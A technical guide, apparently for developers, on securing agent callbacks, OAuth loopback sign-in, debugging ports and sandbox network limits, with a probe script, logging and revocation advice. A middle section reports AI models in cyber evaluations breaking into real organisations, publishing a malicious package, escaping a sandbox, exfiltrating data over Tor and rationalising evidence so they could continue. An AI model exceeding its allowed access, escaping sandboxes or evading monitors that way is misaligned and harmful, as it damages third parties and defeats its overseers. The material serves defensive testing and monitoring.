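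The restrictions also work against DNS rebinding. Only pages loaded over a secure connection can request permission. The rebinding attack on the phone server needs a page loaded over plain HTTP, because the phone server has no certificate for the attacker's domain. A browser that follows the rules should therefore refuse the page's request without showing a prompt.

Still, users can click "allow" without understanding the request. Van Ieperen crawled 45,000 websites and found many local requests, mostly from bot-detection scripts, developer mistakes and sites trying to reach their own apps. If harmless sites often trigger the prompt, people may get used to accepting it. He also found a way to send small amounts of data to a local program without permission. This method works in only one direction, so a website could use it to help track users but not to control an agent's gateway.

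The server can't detect whether a visitor's browser has these protections. OSV says the prompts don't replace checks on the server, and a developer who controls only the server shouldn't rely on them at all.

### Signing in through a loopback port

Attackers can also target the brief listener that a program on the laptop may open to sign in to the issue tracker. With the recommended protections, the sign-in works like this:

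1. The program creates two random values, a verifier and a state. It starts a listener at an address such as `http://127.0.0.1:49152/callback`.
2. It opens the tracker's login page in the browser. The link contains the listener's address, the state and a hash of the verifier, from which nobody can work out the verifier itself.
3. The developer signs in and approves the access.
4. The tracker redirects the browser to the listener with a short-lived code, the state and the tracker's own identifier, called the issuer.
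5. The program checks the state and the issuer, then sends the code and the verifier to the tracker. The tracker hashes the verifier, compares the result with the hash from step 2 and returns an access token if they match.

The verifier and its hash are part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). If another program on the laptop intercepts the code, it can't exchange the code for a token without the verifier.

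Checking the state protects against an attacker's page that sends the browser to the listener with a code from the attacker's own account. Without this check, the program might connect to that account, and the attacker could read whatever the agent later saved there. The listener should ignore any request with the wrong state and keep waiting for the real one until a short time limit expires.

The issuer matters for programs that use several sign-in services. Suppose the developer starts to sign in to a malicious service, which redirects the browser to the tracker's login page. The tracker returns a code, but the program treats it as the malicious service's code and sends it there with the verifier. PKCE can't prevent this because the malicious service receives both the code and the verifier. If the program checks the issuer first, it can detect that the code came from the tracker and stop.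 The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol requires clients to make this check but only recommends that sign-in servers include the issuer, so some clients will have nothing to check.

Many services don't enforce these protections. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers with OAuth and found that 81 (68.1 percent) accepted sign-ins without PKCE or with a weak form of it. Only three had problems with the state parameter. All 119 let new clients register automatically, so the results may not apply to services that approve each client by hand. A client should use PKCE even if the service doesn't require it.

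None of these checks stops a malicious program from starting its own sign-in under a familiar name, because the program creates its own verifier and state, and these will match. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the approval page show where the code will go, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show this. Showing the destination helps when it is an unfamiliar website, but helps less when it is a port on localhost, because legitimate desktop programs use those too. The developer should refuse any sign-in request they didn't just start.

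The device-code method needs no listener. The program requests a short code from the sign-in service and shows it to the developer, who enters it on the service's website, on a phone if they like. Meanwhile, the program polls the service until the developer approves the sign-in. The method works well on a remote machine with no browser, if the service supports it.

However, device codes are easier to abuse remotely. An attacker can start a sign-in on their own computer and send the code to the developer in a convincing message. If the developer enters it, the attacker's program gets the access token. This trick doesn't work with a loopback redirect, which sends its result to the machine where the browser is running. The loopback method is therefore better when the program and the browser are on the same machine.

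### Browser debugging ports

Agents that operate a web browser often control it through a debugging port, by default 9222 in Chrome. A program that can connect to this port can read open pages, copy login cookies and act on any site where the user is signed in. The developer should give the agent a separate browser profile with no personal logins and close that browser when the job ends. Chrome can also accept debugging commands without a port, through a pipe from the program that started it. A client that connects to a debugging port can also expose its own credentials. OSV's *GHSA-v3j7-34xh-6g3w* (2026) describes how OpenClaw included its gateway token when it checked whether a local debugging port was available, so another program listening on that port could collect the token.

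## Testing the limits, watching them and cutting access off

The limits on a callback depend on settings in several programs, and one wrong setting can leave a path open without anyone noticing. In 2026, models from several large AI companies reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline.

### A connection that nobody knew was open

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model tries to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security company, builds such exercises for several AI developers.

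In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts didn't say which systems were in scope. In seven runs, the models broke into real organisations' systems, and in one of these a model first published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers ran. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular and says that neither company knew the connection was open.

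Other developers had the same problem with Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models had also been wrongly told they had no internet access, and that one of them exploited a real website. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to a Reuters story carried by CTV News. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* quotes Google as saying its model entered three outside websites in May and stopped each time.

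Watching the exercises for trouble was a poor way to find the open connection. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in. At that rate, a team that watched 100 runs would have had a 99.6 percent chance of seeing no break-in. One attempt to reach an outside website before the first run would have revealed the open connection.

The models' own judgement was an unreliable backup. Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been too ready to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

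In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now asks its testing partners to verify the network isolation before every evaluation, keep API keys outside the test environment and monitor each run as it happens. Prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises to document each exercise more clearly and calls for a fresh check before each run.

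These checks can find an open path but not an unknown flaw in the sandbox. In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's models used such a flaw to escape a test environment, and they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A sandbox with access to valuable systems therefore needs a separate firewall around it.

### Probing the sandbox from inside

Suppose the developer has set up Claude Code on Linux for the billing tests, with only PyPI and GitHub on the list of allowed domains. To test the limits, the developer needs some harmless targets that would answer if a request got through. These commands, run in an ordinary terminal, start a test page on the laptop:

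```bash
mkdir probe
echo PROBE-REACHED > probe/index.html
python3 -m http.server 8099 --bind 127.0.0.1 --directory probe
```

The developer serves the same page from a second computer, at 192.168.1.30, and creates a DNS record that points `loop-test.example.corp` to 127.0.0.1. That name also has to be on the list of allowed domains during the test, or the proxy would refuse it before checking its address.

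The probes fit in a short script, `probe.sh`:

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
probe() { echo "== $1"; shift; "$@"; echo "exit code $?"; }
direct=(curl -sS -m 10 --noproxy '*')
proxied=(curl -sS -m 10 --noproxy '' -x "$HTTP_PROXY")

probe "home directory"    touch ~/sandbox-probe
probe "allowed host"      "${proxied[@]}" -I https://pypi.org/simple/
probe "unlisted host"     "${proxied[@]}" -I https://example.com
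probe "without proxy"     "${direct[@]}" -I https://pypi.org/simple/
probe "loopback, direct"  "${direct[@]}" http://127.0.0.1:8099
probe "loopback, proxied" "${proxied[@]}" http://127.0.0.1:8099
probe "private address"   "${proxied[@]}" http://192.168.1.30:8099
probe "metadata address"  "${proxied[@]}" http://169.254.169.254/
probe "Docker socket"     "${direct[@]}" \
  --unix-socket /var/run/docker.sock http://localhost/version
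probe "name for loopback" "${proxied[@]}" http://loop-test.example.corp:8099
```

The developer first runs the script in an ordinary terminal, where every target should answer, except for the metadata address if the machine is a laptop. The developer then deletes the `sandbox-probe` file, asks Claude to run `bash probe.sh`, and compares the results.

| Probe | Expected result in the sandbox | What could make the result misleading |
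|---|---|---|
| Write to the home directory | Refused | The developer has allowed writing there |
| Allowed host | Headers from PyPI | The command ran outside the sandbox |
| Unlisted public host | Refused by the proxy | The laptop is offline |
| Allowed host without the proxy | No connection | The laptop is offline |
| Unlisted loopback port | No `PROBE-REACHED`, directly or through the proxy | The test page isn't running |
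| Private address | Refused by the proxy | The second computer is off |
| Metadata address | Refused by the proxy | Nothing answers there on a laptop |
| Docker socket | No connection | Docker isn't running |
| Test name for loopback | Refused by the proxy | The name isn't on the allowed list |

`curl` returns exit code 0 even when the proxy answers with its own refusal page, so a 0 doesn't always mean that the request reached its target. The developer should look for `PROBE-REACHED` in the output and check that the test page's log shows no new requests. On a cloud workstation, any reply from the metadata service, even an error such as 401, means that the request got through and the test failed.

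If the Docker probe connects on Linux, the optional filter for Unix sockets is probably missing. The `/sandbox` panel in Claude Code shows whether it is installed. If the company sends traffic through its own proxy, the last probe tests that proxy's address check instead of Claude Code's. That probe uses a fixed DNS record, so it can't show whether the sandbox resists DNS rebinding.

#### When a command runs outside the sandbox

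A successful job can also mislead the developer into thinking the new port rule works. The billing tests may have connected to the database only because Claude retried them outside the sandbox, the command matched an old exclusion, or the sandbox never started.

Anthropic warns that commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox too, so the developer has to ask Claude to run the probes. In manual mode, a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" appears when Claude retries a command outside the sandbox, unless a matching permission rule suppresses it. An "ask" rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)` restores the prompt. The test script can also check that it is sandboxed by first trying to write to the home directory and stopping if the write succeeds.

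The developer should rerun the probes after changing the settings or updating Claude Code, the operating system or the company proxy. The developer should then remove the test name from the allowed list.

### Probing a local listener from outside

The server that installs builds on the test phone needs different probes, because the danger there comes from callers outside the sandbox. This command sends a valid token with the wrong `Origin` header:

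```bash
curl -i http://127.0.0.1:8765/mcp \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $PHONE_TOKEN" \
  -H "Origin: https://evil.example" \
  -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
  -H "Accept: application/json, text/event-stream" \
  --data @list-tools.json
```

The file `list-tools.json` holds a complete MCP request for the server's list of tools, which installs nothing. The developer changes one detail at a time:

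| Token | `Origin` header | Other change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | `http://localhost:8765` | None | The list of tools |
| Valid | `https://evil.example` | None | Refused, usually with status 403 |
| None | `http://localhost:8765` | None | Refused, usually with status 401 |
| Valid | `http://localhost:8765` | `Host` set to `evil.example:8765` | Refused |
| Valid | `http://localhost:8765` | Sent from a second computer to 192.168.1.20 | No connection |

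If the developer leaves out the token while testing a request from the wrong origin, the server may refuse the request without checking the origin. A malformed request has the same problem, since the server rejects it whatever the headers contain. The developer can interpret the refusals only if the request in the first row succeeds. Each connection method needs its own set of probes.

### What to log

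For each callback, the log should record the time, user, session, operation and arguments, whether the server allowed the request, and how much data it returned. The log should identify the credential by name but never contain the secret itself. It should be stored on a machine that the agent can't write to.

Providers' logs don't cover everything. OpenAI's audit logs record when someone creates, updates or deletes a tunnel, but the tunnel doesn't produce compliance events for individual transport requests, logins or polling. If ChatGPT calls the tool server as a custom app, separate app logs record the call. `tunnel-client` doesn't log raw HTTP traffic by default.

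If a thief uses a stolen runtime key to start another copy of `tunnel-client`, the tunnel's audit log shows nothing unusual because the tunnel's settings haven't changed. The company can compare ChatGPT's app log with the tool server's log. A call that appears only in ChatGPT's log may have gone to the thief, although a timeout could look the same. A call that appears only in the tool server's log may have come from another OpenAI product that can use the tunnel.

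Ordinary security software records that a program started or tried to connect somewhere, but rarely why. To help explain why Codex acted, OpenAI exports the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP use and the network proxy's decisions. These records can contain confidential data, so they need access limits and a deletion date. OpenAI's sample settings send them to a collector on a localhost port. If sandboxed commands can reach that port and the collector requires no login, a hostile command could add false entries.

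Transcripts are a poor substitute for a complete log of outgoing connections, which is a more direct way to find runs that reached the internet. Anthropic's first review missed one set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity.

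### Signals worth an alert

A network alert can help a lot, even when models are given internet access on purpose. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the last day, an alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, whereas Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

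AISI's alert came from general security monitoring and may have missed up to three days of activity. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also plans tighter network controls and will require a reason for granting internet access.

Rare incidents make broad alerts hard to use. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real incident. Irregular's task was especially hard because its models were supposed to carry out attacks. The billing agent has no such excuse, so a few specific signals can be enough:

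| Signal | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A request to the metadata address or an unlisted local port | Hostile code looking for credentials or services |
| A command outside the sandbox without a recorded approval | A forgotten exception or a silent fallback |
| A new tunnel, or an existing one with a new organisation attached | Someone widening access |
| A tunnel or environment worker on an unfamiliar machine | A stolen credential |
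| A sudden rise in searches, returned data or spending | A prompt injection or a stolen key |
| A failed address check in the tunnel proxy | A changed DNS record or a wrong setting |
| Repeated wrong origins or tokens at a local listener | A hostile web page or local program |

Unexpected connections to public tunnel services should also trigger an alert. In AISI's tests, one OpenAI model used such a service to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet. A rule that blocks only incoming connections wouldn't have prevented this.

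Spending limits matter because a thief may only want free computing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake.

The most serious signals should stop the session automatically. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In its tests, live monitoring of this kind reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A rule that blocks connections to unlisted destinations avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on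 the model's reasoning.

### Cutting off access after a suspected breach

Anthropic gives an order for responding when someone may have stolen a tunnel token or private key, or taken over the proxy's machine. For the billing tracker, the company would:

1. Stop the connector and proxy on its own machine.
2. Detach the tracker's tool server from every agent session and stop naming it in new requests.
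3. Archive the tunnel, which invalidates its token and detaches its domain.
4. Report the suspected breach to Anthropic.
5. Set up a new tunnel and replace the OAuth tokens that the tool server issued.
6. Read the logs from the connector, proxy and tool server for the period in question.
7. Restore the service once the logs show what happened and the company has fixed the cause.

The company can take the first step without waiting for the provider, but that step stops only the company's own copy of the software. With OpenAI's tunnel, a thief's copy might then receive every request, because no other client would be taking any. The company should therefore detach the server and revoke the credential within minutes, before starting a long investigation.

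Anthropic's emergency stop command for Docker, `docker compose down --timeout 0`, also removes the containers. With Docker's default settings, this deletes their logs too, which would leave little to read in step 6. If the company doesn't copy its logs to another machine, it can run `docker compose stop --timeout 0` instead, save the logs and then remove the containers.

If the tool server itself may be compromised, the company has to replace not only the OAuth tokens but also the server's login to the tracker and any other secret stored on that machine.

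#### How soon revocation takes effect

| Action | When it takes effect | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke an Anthropic environment key | On the environment worker's next call | Commands already running on the machine |
| Stop `tunnel-client` | Requests fail once it disconnects | Another copy with the same key |
| Replace Anthropic's tunnel token | For new connections | Connections that are already open |
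| Archive Anthropic's tunnel | Invalidates the token; no exact time documented | Use of OAuth tokens stolen earlier |
| Change someone's OpenAI tunnel role | Up to 30 minutes for a new role; no time given for a removal | Possibly the person's existing access |
| Tighten Claude Code's file limits during a session | From the next sandboxed command | A command that is already running |

Anthropic gives the clearest guarantee for the environment key, but revoking that key doesn't stop a hostile program already running on the company's machine, so someone still has to destroy the sandbox. In an emergency, the company shouldn't rely only on removing a role to cut off access through OpenAI's tunnel. It should also revoke the runtime key and delete the tunnel.

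If the documentation doesn't specify how long a credential keeps working after it is revoked, the company can measure the delay with a test tunnel and a harmless tool. One person sends a request every few seconds while another revokes the credential, and they record the time between the revocation and the last successful request. The test also shows whether the people on duty have the permissions they need.

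### Removing paths that nobody uses

A monthly review can start from the list of callbacks. Each entry needs an owner, a purpose, the date of its last use and an expiry date. The reviewer then compares the list with the actual settings, which may contain access that nobody wrote down:

- In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a website saves a `WebFetch(domain:...)` rule, which also lets sandboxed commands reach that site in later sessions. A plain "Yes" lasts only for the current session.
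- Old entries in `excludedCommands` and `allowUnixSockets` may belong to finished projects.
- Tunnels may still have routes, Harpoon targets or attached organisations from a trial.
- Environment keys, paired devices and OAuth grants may belong to people who have changed jobs.

If nobody has used a path since the last review, the owner should switch it off, then delete it two weeks later unless someone needs it back. The owner can switch a path for a yearly task on again when the task is due. When the company retires one of Anthropic's tunnels, it should stop the software, archive the tunnel and delete the stored secrets. For the Docker installation, the keys and certificates are in the `data/` directory, and the token may be there or in the shell's environment.

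A new model is another reason for a review. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when it tested earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. A company that gives the billing agent a stronger model should check whether the old permissions are still acceptable, even if no settings have changed. It should also rerun the probes, including one for each path it has removed.
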